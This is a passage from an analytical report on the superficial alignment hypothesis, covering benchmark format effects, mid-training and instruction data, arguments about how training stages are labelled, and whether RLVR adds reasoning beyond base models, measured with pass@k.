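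Li and colleagues raise the possibility of overlap for other developers' models, citing an earlier report that some appeared to have been trained on GSM8K problems without this being disclosed. But they don't describe their own instruction data or report checking it against the tests. Checking would be the most direct way to rule out overlap. Another way would be to use newly written questions of the same type, as GSM1k does for GSM8K.

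Format is easier to isolate on multiple-choice tests, because there are two ways to score them. Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia, and the options are Sydney, Canberra, Perth and Melbourne. In letter scoring, the prompt lists all four options with letters, and the model must give the highest probability to "B". In option-text scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the model must give "Canberra" a higher probability than the other three names. Both methods require the model to have learned the capital, but letter scoring also requires it to connect an option with its letter. A model that can't do this will get about 25% on letter scoring, whatever else it has learned.

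For ARC and HellaSwag, Li and colleagues normally computed one score from the text of the answer options and another from their letters, then reported the higher one. If they did the same here, the ARC scores for the run on natural text alone may have come from option text, while the scores for the run with instruction data may have come from letters. Part of the 17-point gain would then be a difference between two tests.

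The HellaSwag results are some reason to suspect this. Bilibili also released a pair of models, with and without instruction data, that were trained for longer as the learning rate fell. In that pair, the model with instruction data scored 18 points *higher* on HellaSwag (80.69 versus 62.63). A different scoring method could explain the reversal, but so could the longer training.

A model also has to learn the letter format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when in training facts became answerable in different formats. Sentence completion emerged at 70,000 steps, open questions at 85,000 and multiple choice at 99,000. Statement verification emerged only at a checkpoint from a later training stage for long texts.

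This may explain a result that puzzled the Bilibili team. Their model scored about 26% on MMLU, roughly chance, over the first trillion tokens. Between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens it rose to about 33%, although the data mix hadn't changed. The first trillion tokens had probably already taught the model some of the answers, and it then began to pick up the test's format. The instruction data may have continued that process later.

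### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about tests in choosing training data, such as adding instructions or question-and-answer templates. This differs from training on the test's own questions, because a model can get better at multiple choice in general without seeing any MMLU questions. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. To adjust for it, they recommend tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them.

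They tried this on 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. To each test's results they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing used in pretraining, c is the point at which models begin to beat chance, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ measures how much better the newer models did for the same computing. They chose this date because developers' reports had begun to mention practices such as putting instruction data into pretraining.

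Before any tuning, θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant.

They also recreated the gap on purpose by tuning copies of the older models on the task data. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. Tuning both the copies and the originals then removed this lead.

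On MMLU, the newer models' advantage disappeared without any tuning when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored models on the text of the answer options instead of the letters. ARC and HellaSwag showed the same pattern, with no significant gap on option text and a large one on letters. So the newer models were probably better at the multiple-choice format than older models with the same compute, but didn't know more of the answers. If the seven-point difference in Bilibili's experiment has the same cause, it should shrink or vanish with option-text scoring. Bilibili released both versions of its model, so other researchers can test this.

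The argument is weaker for GSM8K. The benchmark has no answer options to score, so the conclusion rests on tuning alone. With 600,000 maths problems in the tuning data, the older models may have learned some mathematics that the newer ones already knew. Equal scores after tuning therefore don't show that tuning teaches only test technique. Raghavendra's rising GSM8K scores left the same question open.

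Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later applied the method more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 tests and checked whether the tests ranked the models in the same order. Kendall's τ, their measure of agreement, is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs. Its average rose from 0.52 without tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two tests agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time on average without tuning and 88% with it.

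Zhang and colleagues also found that base models that were better at predicting text before tuning tended to do better on the tests afterwards. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis fairly well, since it suggests that a general ability from earlier training largely determines how good a model can become. However, the models' ranking doesn't measure how much tuning taught them, since it could stay the same even if they all learned a great deal.

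The choice of tuning data can also affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tuned one small Qwen maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They proposed replacing the tuning set with reinforcement learning. The model first trains on one problem with a known answer. It then trains on the test questions and is rewarded for agreeing with the most common answer among its own attempts.

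Before this adjustment, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat their base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the gap nearly vanished, although models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept a lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task. In a separate check, the adjusted models did almost as well on questions held out of the adjustment, so they hadn't simply fitted the test questions. But the base model had now been through reinforcement learning too, and may have learned some of what the fine-tuned models had learned before the adjustment. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as the tuning on GSM8K.

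### Which mid-training data still helps after fine-tuning

In their mid-training experiments, Liu and colleagues also gave each model the same fine-tuning before measuring it. They pretrained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on web text for 128 billion tokens. Partway through, they replaced some of the web text with code, maths problems, instructions, general questions and answers, or better web pages. A control model continued on ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned every model on Python code, GSM8K, science questions or LIMA's examples, and measured its loss on held-out examples of the same kind.

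The table shows some of the losses for the 1-billion-parameter model. Lower is better.

| Data added in mid-training | Python | GSM8K | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 |
| Code (20% of the mix) | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 |
| Maths (12%) | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 |
| Instructions from Flan (5%) | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 |
| General questions and answers (20%) | 2.174 | 0.943 | 3.315 |

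Mid-training on code helped with code, and mid-training on maths helped with maths. The 0.286 drop in loss on Python means the model gave the correct next token about a third more probability on average. On GSM8K the equivalent improvement was about 10%. Mid-training helped most when the fine-tuning data resembled the mid-training data but not ordinary web text. Instruction data barely helped with anything, even LIMA's examples.

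This result can be compatible with Bilibili's large gains because the two teams tested their models at different stages. Bilibili tested straight after mid-training, while Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models first, which would have taught the control model any format that the others already knew. If instruction data mainly teaches format, its advantage should appear in Bilibili's test and disappear after fine-tuning. The code and maths data, by contrast, gave the models something that the same fine-tuning could not fully supply.

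The comparison isn't quite fair to instruction data, though, because Flan made up only 5% of the mix and entered at step 40,000 of about 61,000, while the code entered at step 6,000. By these figures, the model saw only about 2 billion tokens of Flan. The maths data also consisted of problems with step-by-step solutions, which many developers would count as instruction data. So the content of the examples may matter much more than their question-and-answer layout.

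Timing made a large difference. In further tests with code on the two smaller models, an 80% share worked best if it began early, but did much worse than a 10% share if it began after 105 billion tokens. A model that switched to 10% code after 42 billion tokens had a lower loss than one that switched to 30% after 84 billion, even though it trained on less code in total (about 8.6 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion).

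Liu and colleagues suggest that models become less able to adapt as training continues. A simpler explanation may be that the learning rate fell throughout training, so later data changed the weights less. Li and colleagues at Bilibili similarly found that adding better text in the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but hurt slightly when it had been falling along a cosine curve. They conjecture that in the second case the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new text.

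Liu and colleagues also compared mid-training with continued pretraining, in which the model switches entirely to specialised text. They measured forgetting by the loss on ordinary web text after fine-tuning. These are the results for the 160-million-parameter model.

| Training before fine-tuning | Python: task / web text | GSM8K: task / web text |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.314 / 5.254 | 1.163 / 5.308 |
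| Mid-training with a mixture | 2.134 / 5.079 | 1.114 / 5.230 |
| Continued pretraining | 2.219 / 5.369 | 1.159 / 5.326 |

Mid-training gave better results on the task and less forgetting than continued pretraining, which Liu and colleagues attribute to keeping general text in the mix. But the continued-pretraining runs also switched data much later. For code, mid-training began after 12.6 billion tokens and continued pretraining after 83 billion. Since the timing experiment showed that a large share of code works badly late in training, the late start could explain some or all of the difference.

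Their last experiment compared each layer's activity before and after fine-tuning on code. The final layer changed less in models that had already seen code in mid-training, but the fine-tuned models ended up similar to one another either way. So mid-training can make fine-tuning look more superficial in studies that judge post-training by how much it changes a model internally, just as it can in the token test.

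All of these models were small, and the effect of late training data seems to depend on size. Meta finished training Llama 3 in 2024 with "annealing", a short form of mid-training. In Meta's tests, annealing improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K validation problems by 24.0%, but the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. Perhaps the larger model could already use what it had learned about maths without further training. It may also have had little room to improve on such easy problems. The gains in Bilibili's 1.9-billion-parameter model may not carry over to much larger ones.

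### Questions before documents

Besides adding to what a model already knows, instruction data may change what the model learns from other text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tested this with Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, most of which were new to Llama-2. They used 1,720 articles, with questions and answers about them, as practice, and set aside another 256 to test how well the model learned new facts.

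The usual method is to train on all the articles first and then on the practice questions. Jiang and colleagues instead trained on the practice questions and their articles together before training on the new articles, a method they call pre-instruction-tuning. The table shows how many questions about the new films the models answered exactly, without seeing the articles again.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
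|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions and articles, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |

An extra round of questions at the start brought the 7B model to 48.1%. None of these practice questions were about the test films, so they couldn't have supplied the answers and must have changed what the model learned from the articles that followed. For example, a practice question might be "Who edited *Oppenheimer*?", where the article has only "editing was handled by Jennifer Lame". To answer, the model has to connect the editor with the film. Learning to make that connection helps when it trains on an article about *Barbie*.

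Training on the questions alone was not enough for the 7B model, which scored only 28.6% when Jiang and colleagues left out the practice articles, although the 70B model reached 49.7%. Order also mattered. The 7B model scored 38.2% when it was trained on each practice article's questions several times before the article, and 27.2% when the questions came afterwards. The gap was much smaller, 45.9% against 43.2%, when the questions and articles alternated over several passes. The method also worked across subjects. After practice on topics other than film, the 7B model scored 36.9%, compared with 23.6% for the usual order.

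A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the model had, in one sense, learned all the facts, since by the end of training it could predict the articles almost perfectly. The practice questions might only have made those facts easier to retrieve. But tuning on questions afterwards raised the score by less than three points, so the usual kind of post-training couldn't retrieve most of them. Facts that the model can recite only as part of an article are much less useful than facts it can give in answer to a question, and whether they count as knowledge depends on what "knowledge" means in the hypothesis.

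Mixing instruction data into mid-training weakens LIMA's division between knowledge learned first and format learned later. The model trains on questions while it is still learning from documents, so practice with the format can affect how it learns new facts. Some of Bilibili's gain on MMLU could therefore come from knowledge in the books and encyclopedias that both models were trained on, even if the instruction data contained none of the answers.

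The results from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this effect is small on MMLU, since newer models had no clear advantage when scored on option text. The facts tested in MMLU may appear on the web in so many forms that a model can learn them in a usable form without practice questions. The effect could be larger for facts that appear in only a few documents, such as facts about a new film. To test this, a developer could add new documents to both of Bilibili's runs and later give the model trained on natural text the same instruction data. If both models then answered questions about those documents equally well, the instruction data would only have taught a format. If the model that received the instruction data later still did worse, the order of training would have changed what the model knows.

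## When the hypothesis becomes true by definition

Bilibili compared two runs that differed only in their data, so the comparison didn't depend on whether the instruction data counted as pretraining or alignment. LIMA's hypothesis does depend on that classification, because it says that nearly all learning happens during pretraining. Since LIMA, developers have moved a lot of training data across the boundary between the two stages.

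### The relabelling argument

1. Take a finished model and the full sequence of data that its developers trained it on.
2. Pick a point in the sequence. Call everything before it pretraining and everything after it alignment.
3. Move the point later, so that more of the sequence counts as pretraining. The weights stay the same, and so does every answer the model gives.
4. Whatever the model learned between the old point and the new one now counts as learned in pretraining, so the hypothesis looks truer than before, or at least no less true.
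5. Move the point to the very end. The hypothesis is now true of any model at all, including one that learned all its mathematics in the last week of training.
6. So unless something besides the label fixes the point, the truth of the hypothesis depends on how people divided the sequence and gives no information about how the model learned.

The argument doesn't affect LIMA's own experiment, where the point fell between LLaMA 65B and the thousand examples. It applies when people reuse LIMA's sentence for models whose developers divided the training differently. s1 and LIMO already came close to step 5 by crediting pretraining with abilities that a finished assistant may have acquired in post-training.

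No published author appears to make this argument in full, though several come close. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, called LIMA's phrasing "a bit vague" and instead attacked the prediction about small tuning sets, which could at least turn out false. Tu and colleagues call mid-training "theoretically nebulous" because developers use the word for different things. The phi-3.5 report uses it for adding multilingual and long-document data, and the Yi-Lightning report for a controlled shift in the data mix. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, Raffel suggests that many leading models come from semi-isolated teams, each responsible for one part of the work, and doubts that development really divides that way. If he's right, the line between training stages may reflect how companies organise their teams as much as how models learn.

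### Token shares

Vergara-Browne and colleagues collected token counts that show how much the label matters for two open models. The table gives alignment's share of all training tokens.

| What counts as alignment | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 0.33% | 0.73% |
| Mid-training and post-training | 28.8% | 3.2% |

In the first row, alignment is a tiny part of training for both models. In the second, it is more than a quarter of SmolLM3's training but still very little of Olmo 3's. Hugging Face's division leaves the large reasoning step out of post-training, which gives a third figure for SmolLM3 of 0.02%. SmolLM3's share can vary by a factor of more than a thousand depending on the division used, even though the weights are the same.

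Even if everyone agreed on where to draw the line, token share would be a poor measure of what a model learned. The 0.33% figure counts each unique token once, and counting all four passes through SmolLM3's reasoning data raises it to about 1.3%. A small share can also be plenty of data from which to learn something new. At four bytes per token, SmolLM3's post-training data fills 150 gigabytes, while its weights fill about 6.

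Tokens also differ in how much they change a model. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty barely changes the weights, but a few billion tokens of unfamiliar material can change them a lot. *PRISM*, a study of mid-training on Granite, Llama and Mistral base models, used about 27 billion tokens, equal to 0.24% of the tokens used to train SmolLM3. According to IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power*, mid-training improved the models' overall reasoning three- to fourfold.

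The number of tokens a model writes during reinforcement learning isn't comparable with the number of tokens it reads from books. Shares of computing time differ from shares of tokens. For EngGPT2, post-training took less than 2% of the GPU hours. But in the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), head of pretraining at the developer Arcee AI, cites an interview in which the head of Xiaomi's MiMo lab described using roughly equal amounts of computing for pretraining and post-training. Computing time doesn't measure learning either, since a failed attempt at a problem can take as much of it as a successful one without the model learning anything.

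### Four versions of the claim

LIMA's sentence can be read in at least four ways, and relabelling affects them differently. The classification and the conditions for refutation in this table are this report's analysis and don't come from any of the papers.

| Version | Claim | Does relabelling change its truth? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By stage | The released base already has nearly all the finished model's knowledge and capabilities. | Yes | Many facts or skills that the finished model has and that no short prompt or light tuning can get from the released base |
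| By data type | Raw text supplies knowledge and capabilities, and demonstrations supply format. | Only if people redefine "demonstration" | Important skills that models learn from demonstrations but not from raw text on the same subject |
| By information | A short program is enough to get a named checkpoint to a high score on many complex tasks. | No | Proof that few such tasks have a short enough program |
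| By cause | If developers removed the demonstrations from every stage and retrained, the model would lose only its format. | No | A loss of ability that remains after light tuning |

People usually mean the version by stage, which is hard to test because a base model that fails a question may only have been continuing the text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a base model only produces a plausible continuation. They gave 13 base models thousands of prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and most of the models usually continued with "Sam made dinner.", which is valid. But when the second sentence was "Sam made dinner.", the same models usually continued with "Ann had lunch.", which doesn't follow. Simply completing the pattern with the name not yet repeated would produce both answers.

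Chan and colleagues conclude that neither the valid answers nor the fallacies show much about the models' ability to reason. They didn't test any tuned models, so the experiment doesn't show that post-training would fix the fallacy. But it does suggest that a base model's success or failure on a prompt is weak evidence of whether it has a skill.

Facts are easier to test, because a base model can't contain facts about events after its training data ends. Raghavendra and colleagues used recent news to show that tuning can add such facts, but a few exceptions don't refute a claim about "almost" all knowledge. Even a clear refutation would apply only to one release. If the next model's developers moved the relevant data into mid-training, the claim could become true of that model's released base.

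The version of the hypothesis defined by data type doesn't depend on what the training stages are called, because a maths problem with a worked solution is a demonstration at any stage. Liu and colleagues found that mid-training on worked maths solutions still helped after every model had received the same fine-tuning, which is some evidence against this version. But their control model was trained on general web text, so the benefit may have come from the subject rather than the form of the examples. A fairer control would be trained on the same mathematics written as ordinary prose.

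Defining a demonstration is harder. For *MAmmoTH2* (2024), researchers took 18 million web documents, stripped out advertisements and page code, and had a language model pick out the questions and answers. They found about 5 million natural question-answer pairs, spread across 30% of the documents. If such a pair is raw text on the original page but a demonstration after extraction, cleaning a file is enough to change its type. Some datasets are labelled as both pretraining and fine-tuning data. Ciarfaglia and colleagues pretrained EngGPT2 partly on Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, which they describe as designed for supervised fine-tuning.

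The version by information uses task complexity, which depends on a checkpoint's weights and not on the name of the stage that produced them. The result can differ between checkpoints of the same model, so any statement of this version has to name the checkpoint. This version is very hard to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues require only that "many" useful tasks have short programs, without fixing a length or a score, and their measurements give only upper bounds on task complexity. To make it testable, researchers could agree in advance on the tasks, the search methods and the limits, for example 10,000 bits and 90% of the finished model's score. Failure to meet those limits would then count against this version, though it wouldn't disprove it.

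Bilibili's two runs come closest to testing the version by cause. If the 16-point gain on GSM8K remained after a little tuning of both models on the format, and didn't come from leaked test questions, it would be strong evidence against this version. But retraining is expensive, and removing one kind of data can have little effect if another kind teaches the same skill. An experimenter who removed worked solutions from the instruction data but left them in the textbooks might wrongly conclude that worked solutions don't matter.

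### Uses of a claim about released bases

A defender could reply that the version by stage is still useful, even if it explains little about how a model acquires its abilities. Most people who tune a model start from whatever the developer released. They need to know whether a thousand examples will be enough or whether they should plan for a million, and it doesn't matter to them when the base model acquired its abilities.

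This seems right if the claim names a particular release. "SmolLM3's released base needs little tuning to become a decent assistant" is testable, and relabelling can't change it. But it doesn't show that the same is true of another company's base, or what a developer could safely leave out when training a new model. Chan and colleagues make a similar concession about benchmarks. They accept that a base model's scores are a convenient way to predict how good the finished model will be, but point out that an improvement after post-training may come from better reasoning or better instruction-following.

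### Order and training objective

Another reply is that the stages are more than labels, because moving data from one to another changes the finished model. Good evidence supports this. In experiments IBM Research describes, models that skipped mid-training and were trained on the same maths and science through reinforcement learning improved only a little. The study's lead author, Bharat Runwal, says mid-training and reinforcement learning are "not interchangeable stages". Tu and colleagues report that teaching maths and code only in post-training can damage general abilities, and that adding them while the learning rate falls works better. They also report that including instruction data in mid-training, even as 1% of the mix, considerably reduces the instruction tuning needed later.

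Earlier training can change what later data teaches. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes giving models mid-training based on different specifications of values, then fine-tuning them all on the same data about cheese preferences. The models then expressed different values about unrelated subjects such as art and transport, each in line with its own specification. Mid-training without the cheese data had a weaker effect. Since the result depended on the combination, there is no obvious way to divide the credit between the two stages.

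All this is compatible with the relabelling argument, which changes only the name and leaves the data where it is. Moving the data produces a different model, and comparing the two models tests a causal claim. The evidence about order is therefore a reason to prefer the causal version of the hypothesis.

Step 6 requires an independent reason for drawing a line, and the training objective might still provide one. Chan and colleagues defend the distinction between base and tuned models against the objection that it is "fuzzy from a data perspective". They point out that instruction tuning marks the user's and the assistant's turns and trains only on the response. They also argue that developers select post-training data for correct answers, whereas pretraining data includes mistakes, some of them deliberate. For example, they found a passage in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus that shows a common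 error in applying supply and demand.

But these criteria classify mid-training differently. It uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, and Chan and colleagues count it as part of pretraining. Its data, though, often consists of solutions that developers picked for their quality, which would group it with post-training. Selection for correctness is also an unreliable sign of post-training, since nearly half the solutions in s1's tuning set were wrong.

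Singh finds that the usual stage names get "a bit muddy" and prefers instead to divide training into supervised learning, by predicting the next token, and reinforcement learning. This division is much easier to make, but it puts LIMA's thousand examples in the same group as pretraining, so it can't be used to state LIMA's hypothesis. It suits a newer question, whether reinforcement learning adds abilities that next-token training did not supply.

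### Demonstrations in raw web text

A third reply is that perhaps no checkpoint is a raw base model, free of demonstrations, because the web is full of questions with answers. The evidence for this is strong, and much of it predates ChatGPT. *MFAQ* (2021) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for a tag that site owners use to mark lists of frequently asked questions, and collected 155 million question-answer pairs from 24 million pages. *CCQA* (2021) used similar markup to extract about 130 million pairs, many of them duplicates, from a year of the same archive. Both searches missed pages without the markup, including many forums.

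A model pretrained on a large part of Common Crawl has probably seen many millions of such pairs, so it would have seen questions being answered before it was tuned on a set like LIMA's. This fits LIMA's wording quite well, since under that wording alignment only selects a format. It is a bigger problem for the version by data type, which needs text without demonstrations.

Developers can also increase the share of demonstrations when they decide which web pages to keep. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted the pages of a cleaned web corpus into 24 formats, including question-and-answer forums and tutorials, and used small models to predict which mixture would most help with particular tests. The best mixture for MMLU had more academic writing and more question-and-answer forums, while the best one for HellaSwag had many more tutorials. The paper also tested DCLM-fasttext,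 a widely used quality filter that looks for pages resembling a reference collection "consisting mostly of GPT-4 conversations". A corpus filtered this way contains only web pages, but they were selected because they resemble a chatbot's training data.

Some web pages contain the tests themselves. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of French and English models, notes that question-answer pairs from benchmarks may appear on the web, and the models' developers searched pretraining datasets for MMLU questions to see how common this was. Pages written by chatbots are a newer source of demonstrations. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) predicts that their share of Common Crawl will grow, but says it was probably small in a collection made before 2023. Developers can try to remove chatbot-written pages, as Singh says the makers of MAI-Thinking-1 did.

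The amount of question-and-answer text in pretraining can affect test scores without any mid-training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used language models to rewrite web text in various formats, then pretrained on the results. Question-and-answer lists raised ARC scores by 7.92 points over ordinary web text, but the rewritten formats consistently did worse on HellaSwag. Bilibili's instruction data showed the same pattern. The paper warns against confusing the general quality of pretraining data with "benchmark-format alignment", a close fit to the format of the tests.

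The reply is correct that rawness is a matter of degree, but the differences are large. An early web corpus contained good answers scattered among bad ones, quarrels and unanswered questions. Some developers now include large amounts of purpose-made demonstrations in pretraining. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), that NVIDIA model's pretraining corpus included fine-tuning-style datasets for general subjects, science and code, some of them chosen to teach reasoning. Singh says that the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on such data from the start of pretraining. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes adding more in a later long-document phase.

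The released Ultra base scored 82.0% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 57.6% to 68.4% for four other developers' bases. The demonstrations may explain part of that lead, but the models differ in many other ways. For SmolLM3 or Olmo 3, a researcher can use a checkpoint from before mid-training. If Singh's description is right, Ultra has no equivalent checkpoint, because its training data included demonstrations from the start. To find out what the demonstrations contributed at that scale, NVIDIA would have to repeat the 20-trillion-token pretraining run without them.

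## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning that released base models lack

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a hard case for the superficial alignment hypothesis. It can raise a model's scores on competition maths by tens of points without showing the model any solutions. Either the model could already write those solutions and now writes them more often, or it has learned something new from its own correct and incorrect attempts.

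### How RLVR changes a model

RLVR looks for the weights θ that maximise the expected reward,

J(θ) = E_{x∼D} E_{y∼π_θ(·|x)} [r(x, y)],

where x is a problem from the training set D, y is the model's attempt at it, and r is 1 if a program accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several attempts at each problem and compares them with one another. The advantage of attempt i is

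A_i = [r_i − mean(r)] / std(r).

If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a decisive step or an irrelevant one.

A model that learns only from its own text could still gain new abilities, because its weights change after every round. It might first learn to set up equations more reliably and, hundreds of rounds later, reach solutions it would practically never have reached at the start.

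### Counting attempts with pass@k

To find out whether a base model could already solve a problem, researchers let it try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (its pass@128). If training then raises its single-attempt accuracy to 80%, this large improvement may only mean that the model has become more likely to give an answer it could already produce.

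Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 10, the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting c/n into the first formula instead gives 67%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

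Training can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. For example, suppose a base model solves each of two test problems 1% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while its pass@128 falls from 72% to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern on real tests. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with RLVR-trained versions on six maths test sets, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and gave the base models no worked examples.

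The RLVR models were better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva test set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Of the 30 AIME problems, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 at least once and its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Tests on code and on maths with images gave similar curves, but the starting models in those tests had already been post-trained.

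Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from a set called Omni-MATH. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256.

| Model | Training problems | Unseen Omni-MATH problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
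| After 450 steps | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

Single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 more than doubled after reinforcement learning, although the base model had already solved nearly every problem at least once in 256 attempts. This is good evidence that most of the gain came from raising the probability of correct answers the base model could already produce.

The evidence that RLVR *narrows* what a model can solve is weaker. After 150 steps, the trained model was within a point of the base model's pass@256 on Omni-MATH and slightly ahead on MATH500. It fell clearly behind on unseen problems only later. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the unseen ones, so the model was mostly fitting its 2,000 training problems. That overfitting, rather than RLVR itself, may explain some of the lost coverage.

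To check whether the trained model's solutions were new, Yue and colleagues measured their perplexity under the base model,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P_base(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})),

where T is the length of the answer in tokens. Low perplexity means that the base model finds the text predictable. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the more typical of the base model's own answers, and Yue and colleagues concluded that its reasoning paths were already in the base model. But they used only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive one. If a base model gives 999 tokens of a solution a probability of 0.9 each and the one crucial token a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1.12. If it gives all 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11.

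Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did take a model beyond its base, by the same measure that makes RLVR look superficial. DeepSeek tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and the tuned model stayed well above the base at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. The tuning used a large set of long worked solutions, so it is very different from LIMA's tuning on a thousand examples.

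### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k can come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A language model's guesses are usually better than random.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed the problems that the base model sometimes got right without reasoning. Of the remaining hard problems, the base model had a valid solution for 5 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case, and the RLVR model for 4 of 6. Guessing is also much less of a worry for code, which has to pass a whole set of tests.

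These checks show that guessing doesn't explain the main result, but it can be hard to say what counts as a valid solution. Yue and colleagues print two correct AIME solutions that they picked by hand from 2,048 base-model samples. One problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After two failed attempts within the same response, the model found the right formula, so it was hardly guessing blindly. But it then added the items up to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and subtracted 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancelled out, so the model reached the correct answer, 73, through work that wouldn't earn full marks.

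### Whether a rare answer is a capability

A sound solution may not show a capability if it appears only once in a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large, random tokens would eventually produce a proof, but they reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. This reply makes capability a matter of degree, and the hypothesis sets no limit on k.

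Chan and colleagues argue that base models aren't trying to answer correctly. If so, both their successes and their failures are harder to interpret. They point out that a base model might continue a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, because textbooks do this. We can infer little from such a failure about what the model could do with a clearer prompt. Yue and colleagues report that their base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses when prompted without worked examples, so some of the rise in pass@1 must come from learning to answer the question at all.

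On the other hand, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can't solve it in any useful sense. Someone with 128 answers to a maths problem still has to work out which one is right. Identifying an answer that the model gives 1% of the time takes only about 6.6 bits, but storing those bits for each known problem wouldn't help with new ones. RLVR improves accuracy on problems the model hasn't seen, so training must find some general way of favouring good answers. This could be as simple as writing out every step, or it could involve skill at telling a sound argument from an unsound one. Pass@k can't distinguish between these, because it counts a problem as solved if a checker finds any correct answer among the base model's k attempts.

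### Better sampling without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, dealt with this problem by removing the checker. They left the base model's weights alone and drew answers from a sharpened version of its distribution, in which the probability of an answer y is proportional to

p(y | x)^α, with α > 1.

If one complete answer is three times as probable as another under the base model, the ratio becomes 81 when α is 4. Lowering the sampling temperature also favours probable text, but it sharpens each token's distribution separately, without accounting for the text that follows. Karan and Du's method sharpens the distribution over whole answers. It repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses the base model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version.

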